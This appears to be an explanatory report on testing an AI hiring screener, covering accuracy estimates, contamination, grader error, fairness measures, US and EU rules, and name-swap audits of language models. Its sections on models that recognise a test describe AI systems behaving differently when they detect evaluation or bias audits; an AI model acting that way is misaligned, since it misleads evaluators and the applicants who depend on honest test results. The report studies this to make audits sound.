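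The GLMM also separates variance between questions from variance between repeated runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Some table questions were much harder than others, but each tended to get consistent results, whereas the argument questions were more alike in difficulty and got less consistent results. Testers who wanted a better estimate would gain more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the argument task.

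These benefits depend on extra assumptions, for example about how question difficulty is distributed. NIST says the method performs well when the GLMM is well specified, and that evaluators can check some of its assumptions against the data. The benchmarks are ageing, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations. However, the statistical argument doesn't depend on which questions or models the testers use.

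An employer testing one screener once on 2,000 applications has little need for a GLMM. The simple interval of 84.5% to 87.5% is already a valid estimate of generalized accuracy, provided the applications are a fair sample of future ones. A GLMM would be more useful for comparing several screeners on the same applications, because their combined results would help show which applications are hard.

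### Test questions the model has already seen

A model trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers, a problem called contamination. Suppose a screener is right about 78% of the time on new applications, but a quarter of the test applications were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 78 = 83.5% on the test, and will wrongly pass if the required accuracy is between 78% and 83.5%.

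The employer needs to remove near-duplicates as well as exact ones, because people reapply with nearly the same CV. The safest test set contains only applications that arrived after the training data ended, from people who had never applied before. But excluding everyone who reapplies makes the test less like real use, so the testers could also test a separate group of people who reapplied and compare the two scores.

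Public benchmarks are harder to protect because anyone can copy their questions into training data. The network suggests keeping the questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST began a programme based on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations contribute datasets that others cannot access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks.

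Its first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so it can't yet help anyone choose a screener. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but doesn't ensure that they are relevant to a particular use.

### Tests that measure something else

A supplier might advertise its CV screener by quoting the underlying model's score on graduate-level science questions. That score could be accurate and uncontaminated but have little to do with reading CVs. The network advises evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures the quality they care about, measures something related, or predicts an outcome of interest. It also notes that automated scoring can favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score over those that matter.

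Test writers can misjudge how difficult their questions will be for a model. GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled the difficulty of each question, but NIST found only a weak relationship between those labels and how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. The questions that are difficult for models may differ from those that are difficult for humans, or the labels may be wrong even for humans. In either case, a tester who used the questions labelled "hard" to find a model's limits would often choose the wrong questions.

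The employer's own test is much closer to the real task, but it measures the screener's advice, not the hiring decision. Recruiters may correct many of the screener's errors, in which case fewer qualified people will lose their chance than the test suggests, or they may trust it too much and fail to catch its errors. The employer would need a trial with recruiters to find out. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST's ARIA programme includes field testing with human users for similar reasons.

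### Changed inputs and inconsistent runs

Princeton University researchers argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system is reliable. They base this on their own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working as agents that took actions to complete tasks. The study covered more than 500 benchmark runs and used twelve measures of reliability.

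The researchers repeated tasks with instructions reworded to keep the same meaning, with data in different formats, and with deliberate technical faults such as requests that timed out. The agents often handled the faults well, but a simple rewording could make them fail or take different actions. A similar test of the screener would submit the same applications as PDFs and as plain text, with the sections in a different order, and with "2019 to present" written as "since 2019". These changes don't affect whether the applicant is qualified, so if the advice changes, it was wrong for at least one version.

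The Princeton study also ran each task five times under identical conditions, and the agents often produced different outcomes. Two agents with the same 70% accuracy can differ in how consistent they are. If the first always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, it gets those tasks right in all five runs. If the second has a 70% chance of succeeding on any task, it gets only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of tasks right in all five. People can work around the first agent's weaknesses by giving it only the tasks it can do, which isn't possible with the second.

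The screener normally assesses each application once. If it would advance someone on three runs out of five, that person's chance of an interview depends partly on luck. Running all 2,000 applications five times would show how many applicants get mixed results, and the employer could send their applications to a recruiter without the screener's advice.

A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. Princeton University researchers found that among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The findings, which they call preliminary, come from a limited set of benchmarks, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Reliability should therefore be measured again whenever the model changes. The researchers also note that 90% accuracy may be adequate for a system that assists a person but not for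 one that acts alone, which matters if the recruiter has stopped checking the system's advice.

### Errors in the marking

The screener's two possible answers are easy to score. If it also wrote a paragraph explaining its advice, testers would have to judge each paragraph, and they often use another language model to do this. Suppose that model accepts 95% of good explanations but also 30% of bad ones. A screener that writes good explanations 80% of the time would score 0.95 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 82%, and one that writes them 50% of the time would score 62.5%. The first score is 2 points too high and the second is 12.5 points too high, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 19.5.

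The network therefore advises checking a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a way to use that sample to correct the score. In its simplest form, testers take the grader's average over all the cases and subtract the average amount by which its scores exceed the human ones on the sample. If the grader gives 82% overall, and its scores on the sample average 4 points higher than the human ones, the corrected score is 78%. The uncertainty of this correction depends on how many cases people checked, so having the grader score a thousand cases does not make up for people checking only twenty.

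A faulty answer key causes similar problems, particularly for measuring calibration. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that was confident in a correct answer appeared overconfident when the key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

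### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions this, and the network advises evaluators to report such cases and discuss how they affect the results. But a model can detect a test that its reasoning doesn't mention, and measuring this is an open research problem.

A screener that gives only one of two answers provides little evidence of whether it has recognised a test. The testers can at least remove obvious clues, such as invented applicants called "Test Person 14" or two thousand applications with the same date. They can also check whether such clues affect the screener by submitting the same applications with and without them and comparing the advice. If the advice changes more often than it does between two identical runs, the clues are having an effect, and the score from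 the version without them is the better guide to how the screener will treat real applicants.

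## Bias analysis: comparing outcomes between groups

The screener's 86% accuracy covers all applicants together. In a bias analysis, assessors choose the groups to compare and determine or estimate who belongs to each. They choose and justify a fairness measure, then calculate the gap between the groups and its confidence interval. They also check combinations of groups, such as women over fifty.

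The employer divides its 2,000 test applications into two groups, A and B. The figures are invented, like all the screener's results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and advanced | 320 | 140 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 80 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 85% |

Accuracy is almost the same in both groups, but the screener turns down 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 30% in group B. This gap has little effect on accuracy because most applicants in both groups are unqualified, and the screener rejects unqualified applicants equally well in each.

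### Choosing the groups

Assessors can start with the characteristics listed in anti-discrimination law. US guidelines on hiring focus on sex, race and ethnicity. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, starts from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). The Charter also lists age, disability, religion and language.

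A system may also mistreat people who are on no such list, like the screener's career-changers. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of an international specification known as TS 12791, uses the broader term "at-risk group" for any set of affected people whom unwanted bias could harm. Developers have to consider these groups even if the data doesn't identify their members.

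### Four measures of fairness

In the formulas below, P(advance | qualified, A) is the probability that the screener advances a qualified applicant from group A.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(advance | A) = P(advance | B). The screener advances 400 of 1,200 people in group A (33.3%) and 200 of 800 in group B (25%).
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(advance | qualified, A) = P(advance | qualified, B). The rates are 320 out of 400 (80%) and 140 out of 200 (70%).
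- Equal false positive rates, also called predictive equality, require P(advance | unqualified, A) = P(advance | unqualified, B). The rates are 80 out of 800 and 60 out of 600, both 10%.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(qualified | advance, A) = P(qualified | advance, B). Precision is 320 out of 400 (80%) and 140 out of 200 (70%).

Precision matches the true positive rate only by coincidence, as it did in the overall results. Based on the measured rates alone, the screener meets one of the four definitions of fairness.

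### Why the measures conflict

In Napolitano's example, 100 candidates with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for jobs, and 50 of the blue-shoe candidates and 20 of the red-shoe candidates are qualified. Suppose a screening tool recommends 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. It recommends 45 blue-shoe candidates, 40 of them qualified, and 24 red-shoe candidates, 16 of them qualified. The tool fails demographic parity because the selection rates are 45% and 24%, and it fails predictive parity because precision is 89% for the blue-shoe group and 67% for the red-shoe group.

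Correcting either failure causes another. To reach 89% precision for red-shoe candidates while still recommending 16 qualified ones, the tool could recommend only 2 of the 80 unqualified ones. Their false positive rate would then be 2.5%, compared with 10% for blue-shoe candidates. To recommend 45 red-shoe candidates, the tool would have to include at least 25 unqualified people, because only 20 are qualified.

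The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of each group that is qualified. Call this p, and let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. A group's selection rate is

pt + (1 − p)f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

(p₁ − p₂)(t − f)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the tool is as likely to advance an unqualified person as a qualified one. For precision, v, the relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

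v / (1 − v) = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

When two groups have the same t and f, the group with the lower base rate has the lower precision. In the shoe example, t/f is 8 and the base-rate odds are 1 and ¼. Multiplying the base-rate odds by t/f gives precision odds of 8 and 2, or precision of 89% and 67%.

A perfect tool would advance every qualified person and nobody else, so its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision would be the same for both groups, but its selection rates would still be 50% and 20%. When base rates are close, an imperfect tool may have small enough differences on all four measures to fall within a set tolerance. With base rates of 33.3% and 25%, the employer has to decide which measure matters most.

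### Who favours which measure, and why

Demographic parity appeals to people who distrust the record of who is qualified, because it doesn't use that record. Suppose the employer's recruiters wrongly judged 40 qualified people in group B to be unqualified, and the screener, which learned from earlier recruiters, advanced only 4 of them. Group B would actually have 240 qualified applicants, and the screener would have advanced 144 of them, a true positive rate of 60%. The gap with group A would be 20 points, twice what the test found, but the selection rates would not change.

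The usual objection is that an employer can equalise selection rates by advancing unqualified people from one group or rejecting qualified people from another. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to base decisions on race.

Equal opportunity protects qualified applicants, who lose most from a wrong rejection. The employer applied its 5-point tolerance to this measure for that reason.

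False positives matter more when a positive result harms the person, as in a false accusation of fraud. The best-known dispute over false positives concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe relied on predictive parity, so both could be right about the figures.

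Predictive parity suits people who act on the results. A recruiter wants an "advance" recommendation to be equally reliable for every group. After interviewing too many unqualified applicants from group B, the recruiter may start to discount the recommendations for that group.

Napolitano argues that companies that say they are only pursuing efficiency are still making a choice about fairness. Napolitano describes an investigation in France which found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Its owner, Meta, told the French equalities regulator that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested. The regulator nevertheless found discrimination, as a Dutch human rights body had earlier. Napolitano's argument seems right, since a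 system that predicts interest from past behaviour will reproduce past differences unless someone decides that it shouldn't.

A report should include all four measures, which take little extra work to calculate. However, the tolerance applies only to the measure chosen before testing.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted guidelines for assessing hiring tests by comparing groups' selection rates. The agencies included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). An employer can defend a procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is a valid way to judge people for the job.

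The 80% line has exceptions. A smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying, while a larger one may not if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant. The agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job and would not usually examine the screener separately if the recruiters' final choices show no adverse impact.

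Comparing selection rates one job at a time matters because combining jobs can produce a difference between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose an employer advances half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a fifth of all applicants for legal jobs, regardless of group. One group sends 800 applications for warehouse jobs and 200 for legal jobs, and the other sends 200 and 800. The overall selection rates are then 44% and 26%, a ratio of 0.59.

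The guidelines' future is uncertain. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not change the underlying statute or end claims by private parties or claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

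### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The formula appears in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

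Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. Employers must publish the ratios, the selection rates and the number of applicants in each group. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so auditors can complete the audit of a tool with a ratio of 0.5, and applicants, journalists or lawyers have to interpret the figure.

The law would cover the screener only if an employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It would not apply if recruiters treat the screener's advice as a minor factor.

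For a tool that gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can miss bias at the cutoff the employer uses. For example, an employer might interview only the top 5% of scorers. Almost all of them could come from one group, even if two groups are equally likely to score above the median.

The formula also leaves out who is qualified. A screener that made no mistakes on the employer's test would advance 33.3% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. The actual screener has the same ratio, although it rejects 60 qualified people in group B. If it advanced 80% of the qualified people in both groups and kept its false positive rate at 10%, its ratio would rise to 0.825, and it would pass the four-fifths rule that the error-free screener fails. The ratio is a useful warning to investigate, especially where nobody has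 reliable judgements of who is qualified, but it can't show that a screener makes more mistakes about one group.

### What the standards require

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) covers several ways to assess bias, including demographic parity, equality of opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Assessors still have to choose among these measures.

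TS 12791 requires organisations to set tolerances for correctness before they evaluate a system and to justify them in writing. Tolerances for the system's outputs must be expressed as numbers. Organisations must then test the data, the model and the whole system, and compare how correct the outputs are for different groups. If correctness differs, they must tell the relevant people and explain why. The specification also calls for tests of extreme inputs from each at-risk group. For the screener, these might include a CV with a fifteen-year gap or one listing thirty employers.

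The draft European standard goes further by requiring the provider to record its choices in a "bias profile". As Napolitano describes the draft, the provider identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and sets the tolerances before testing. The profile becomes part of the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once. The provider must also show that the system is acceptable, as in an equivalence test.

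The provider still has a lot of freedom. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes in its scope bias that is unwanted according to the provider's and the user organisation's "specification of the AI system". Napolitano objects that only providers and authorities see the profile, so a rejected applicant can't find out which kind of fairness the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Testing is compulsory for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes, so an employer could meet the standard without checking whether its recruiters follow the screener's advice more readily for one group.

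The draft opened for public comment in October 2026 and may change. It could then be published quickly, because the European standards bodies have agreed that a draft can skip the final formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is favourable, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

A model can still treat groups differently after sex or ethnicity is removed from an application, because first names, schools and clubs carry some of the same information. Removing these details also prevents assessors from measuring the difference. TS 12791 recommends keeping group membership as separate data linked to each record. In its example, a credit-rating system never receives a person's gender, but testers have it and can compare results.

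European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The employer can therefore compare women and men more easily than ethnic groups. The 2026 Digital Omnibus widened the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias, which is now in Article 4a. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the conditions for providers of high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control access, record why they needed the data, prevent other parties from accessing them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

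The ban on sharing could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis. The article also creates no general duty to look for bias, so an employer can avoid finding it by not collecting the data. Others think the change goes too far. Mondaq reports that EU data protection authorities supported its aim during negotiations but warned against lowering the protection of personal data. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the campaign group EDRi, argues that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards.

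In the United States, the EEOC guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their hiring tests affect each sex and ethnic group. If an employer has no records and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer adverse impact. On 8 December, Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission had voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex. New York City's audit rule takes its categories from a federal report of this kind, so the city may need to define its own.

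Even where collecting demographic data is legal, some applicants won't provide it. New York requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason. In the rule's example, men and women have selection rates of 48% and 47%, an impact ratio of 0.98, but the calculation omits 250 people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.81. Calculating this extreme case shows how much the missing answers could matter.

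Assessors sometimes estimate membership from names or addresses. Suppose they do this for the screener's 600 qualified applicants, and the estimate is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. They will label 420 people as A, of whom 60 really belong to B, and 180 people as B, of whom 40 really belong to A. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the screener's advice, the true positive rates will appear to be 78.6% and 72.2%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6. More generally,

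measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who belong to A, and b the equivalent share for B. Here the multiplier is 0.86 + 0.78 − 1, or about 0.64. Assessors who know a and b from a smaller sample of people who stated their group can divide by the multiplier to recover the true gap, though its confidence interval widens too.

This correction fails if the mistakes in estimated membership are related to the screener's advice. Suppose names that suggest group B lower a person's chance of advancing, so the screener advances 90 of the 140 qualified group B members with such names but 50 of the other 60. It still advances 140 of the 200, but the estimate puts those 60 people in group A. The measured gap is now nearly 13 points, and dividing by 0.64 would increase the error. Estimated membership can therefore hide or exaggerate bias, and a small gap between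 estimated groups is weak evidence that a system is fair.

### The screener's results by group

The employer knows which group each of its 2,000 applicants belongs to, so the main uncertainty comes from the sample. For an impact ratio, assessors usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers advanced in each group and s₁ and s₂ the selection rates, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

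√[(1 − s₁)/x₁ + (1 − s₂)/x₂]

which is 0.074 for the screener. The impact ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.87. Because 0.8 lies inside the interval, the result doesn't settle whether the screener would meet the four-fifths rule across a larger pool of similar applicants. A US agency could still treat the measured 0.75 as evidence of adverse impact, since a difference this large between the selection rates is very unlikely to be chance.

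The gap in true positive rates is 10 points, with an interval of 2.5 to 17.5. If the screener had advanced group B's 200 qualified applicants at the same rate as group A's, 20 more of them would have advanced. The interval excludes zero, so there is good evidence of a gap, but it includes 5, so the gap could be smaller or larger than the tolerance. The equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from 3.7 to 16.3 points. The screener fails the test because this interval doesn't fit between −5 and +5.

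The assessors should record that the gap "is not shown to be within 5 points". To show that it is more than 5 points, they would need about 4,500 applications in the same proportions, assuming the measured gap stayed at 10. They can ask for changes before collecting those applications.

The false positive rate is 10% in both groups, and the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +3 points. Unqualified people in the two groups therefore have similar chances of being advanced, and the problem mainly affects qualified people in group B. The assessors next read the 60 applications that the screener wrongly rejected. They may find a common cause, such as an unfamiliar qualification. A paired test that changes only the name could show whether the name affects the advice.

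Combinations of groups need checking too, but they may contain very few people. In New York's example audit, every sex and every ethnic group has an impact ratio of at least 0.84, but Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.79. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, so the figure could reflect serious bias or none. New York's rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's numbers.

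Two sexes, seven ethnic groups and four age bands make 56 combinations, which would average about 11 qualified applicants each, far too few to measure a 5-point gap. The employer can pool several years of applications for the few combinations where it has reason to expect a gap, and read individual rejections in the rest.

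## Bias analysis: changing only a name or other detail

The screener wrongly rejected 60 qualified people in group B, and their names may have contributed. A paired test can check this. Testers submit the same application twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B, and compare the advice. Because only the name changes, a consistent difference over many pairs must come from the names.

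The testers should do this with all 2,000 applications, not only the 60. The screener's advice can vary between runs, so some of the 60 would advance by chance on a second run, which would look like bias against group B.

### What the test isolates

The method comes from field experiments on hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

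A paired test isolates the effect of the detail that changed, but it does not measure outcomes for real applicants, who also differ between groups A and B in their schools, careers and ways of writing. A screener that undervalues a qualification common in group B can pass a test that changes only names and still reject the people who hold that qualification. The assessors could run a second paired test that replaces the qualification with an equivalent one.

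A name can suggest a person's education, income or citizenship as well as their ethnic group, so when a system treats two names differently, ethnic group isn't always the reason.

### McNemar's test

Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each. Every candidate appeared under both a white-sounding and a black-sounding name, which gave 24,024 pairs. They instructed each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to interview the candidate by phone.

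GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Those pairs add equally to both totals, so they can't contribute to a gap. In the other 1,396, it advanced only the white-sounding name 953 times and only the black-sounding name 443 times. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this imbalance. If names had no effect, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs going one way and c the other, the test statistic is

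(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a correction that makes the test slightly more conservative. When names have no effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance alone would almost never produce a value of 186.

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, and the gap measures the size of the effect. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of all candidates, so candidates with white-sounding names received only about 2% more callbacks, far less than the 50% in the 2004 experiment. The same gap looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected roughly 10% of candidates with black-sounding names and 8% of those with white-sounding names.

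Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4 points. Two unrelated sets of 24,024 applicants would give an interval about 1.7 times as wide, because differences between applicants would add to the random variation. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole job advertisements, and their conclusions did not change.

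A model's answers can depend on the names even when the gap is near zero, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, had no significant gap but gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Of these, 1,382 favoured the white-sounding name and 1,421 the black-sounding one. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

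### Null and reversed gaps in later models

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Seven favoured black-sounding names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, with strong evidence in each case. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but neither result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing 14 models. The remaining four had no significant gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white-sounding names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of black-sounding names in GPT-4o-mini (2024). GPT-5.4-mini (2026) had no significant gap.

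The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and 10 of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener favouring either group fails to treat applicants equally.

They suggest that developers' later training methods caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Only one of the models they studied dates from 2023, and other models from that time may have behaved differently.

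### A second audit finds almost nothing

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question affects the result. An earlier study had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The main requests concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applications.

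The 36 planned comparisons covered black, Hispanic and Asian names and women's names in each field and format. None remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The method measured disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 as 0.19 and 0.48. For disparities of 0.05 and 0.10, the confidence intervals included zero, so the method couldn't reliably detect effects that small, which is about the size of the effects in dispute.

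The best evidence against a ranking penalty in hiring is an equivalence test that Vohra and Ravikiran added, using a larger sample, after seeing their first estimate. It ruled out an average loss of more than 0.052 places for black-sounding names, which is within their limit of 0.067 places. Their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest effect of any group of names, although the confidence interval for the difference between the two includes zero.

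One of their checks also shows how easily a paired design can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, black-sounding names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points. But their schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications more often than it had white-sounding names. After they corrected for this, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### How far the two studies agree

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
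|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | 5 recent models |
| Hiring profiles | A new one for each of 24,024 pairs | 12, each under 40 names |
| Yes-or-no hiring answers per model | 24,024 for each race | 120 for each race |
| Instructions | Act as a hiring manager, with a job advertisement | Short request to shortlist or not |
| Correction | Bonferroni, 14 models | Benjamini–Hochberg, 36 comparisons |

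The studies have one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured black-sounding names by 1.04 points. The second study collected 120 answers from the model for each race, so a gap of that size would be a difference of about one answer, and the study was too small to confirm or contradict the finding.

Sample size explains less of the difference when the answers from all five models are combined. Applications with Black-sounding names then did 0.2 points worse, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. This interval is narrow enough to make an average advantage of one point unlikely, at least on these profiles. But all the hiring answers came from just 12 profiles. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the application is borderline, and very few of the 12 may have been. Neither study tested this explanation.

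The prompts may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings of their instructions, but both were close to the originals, and the two studies' prompts differ much more. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding realistic context to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of black and female candidates.

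Statistical corrections explain the least, because they remove only two of the nine reversed gaps in the first study, and the combined yes-or-no gap in the second would not be significant even without a correction. In the second study, hiring ratings favoured black-sounding names by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, a difference that was significant before correction but not after. Both studies are therefore compatible with a small advantage for black-sounding names in some recent models, and neither found a significant penalty for them in a recent model.

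### When a model recognises a bias audit

In some of Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names. The models ranked them equal every time. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and called those requests bias tests just as often, so recognising a test doesn't show that they were hiding a preference. Equal ranks are a reasonable answer for identical applications, so this design can't show whether names would matter when applications differ but are close in merit.

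Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other rankings by mixing strong and weak applications. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of these rankings bias tests. When the question listed possible purposes, including a fairness test, they chose that option for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of rankings that contained no demographic contrast. Listing a fairness test as an option made the models appear much better at recognising audits than they were.

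A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced measured bias in almost all the models. The paper treats this as evidence that hidden awareness wasn't driving the original results, because the note would have made little difference if the models had already been aware of the test.

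A model can also recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1% between their compliance rates when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not. The employer can make recognition less likely by sending the two versions of an application in separate sessions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models never described a single application as a bias test unless the question suggested it.

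### Effects hidden in summaries and wording

Some systems summarise an application before anyone judges it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write almost a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed. For one chief executive's job, Llama credited the applicant with a capacity, "the ability to direct staff", when the name was an Asian woman's, and with experience, "staff management", when it was a black man's.

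Two language models then scored each applicant's suitability out of 10. The table shows how often two versions of an application, identical except for the name, fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

| Material the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence, so a comparison of group averages would miss these changes. Names were often not the only cause, since 72% to 88% of the cases that changed unusually much after a name swap also did so when the researchers reran them with the same name. An employer could find many of these unstable cases by running each application twice, without knowing anyone's group.

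Testers can also mistake an effect of other wording for an effect of the name. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a further experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers changed these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions affected salary estimates in all four models tested, while the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only some.

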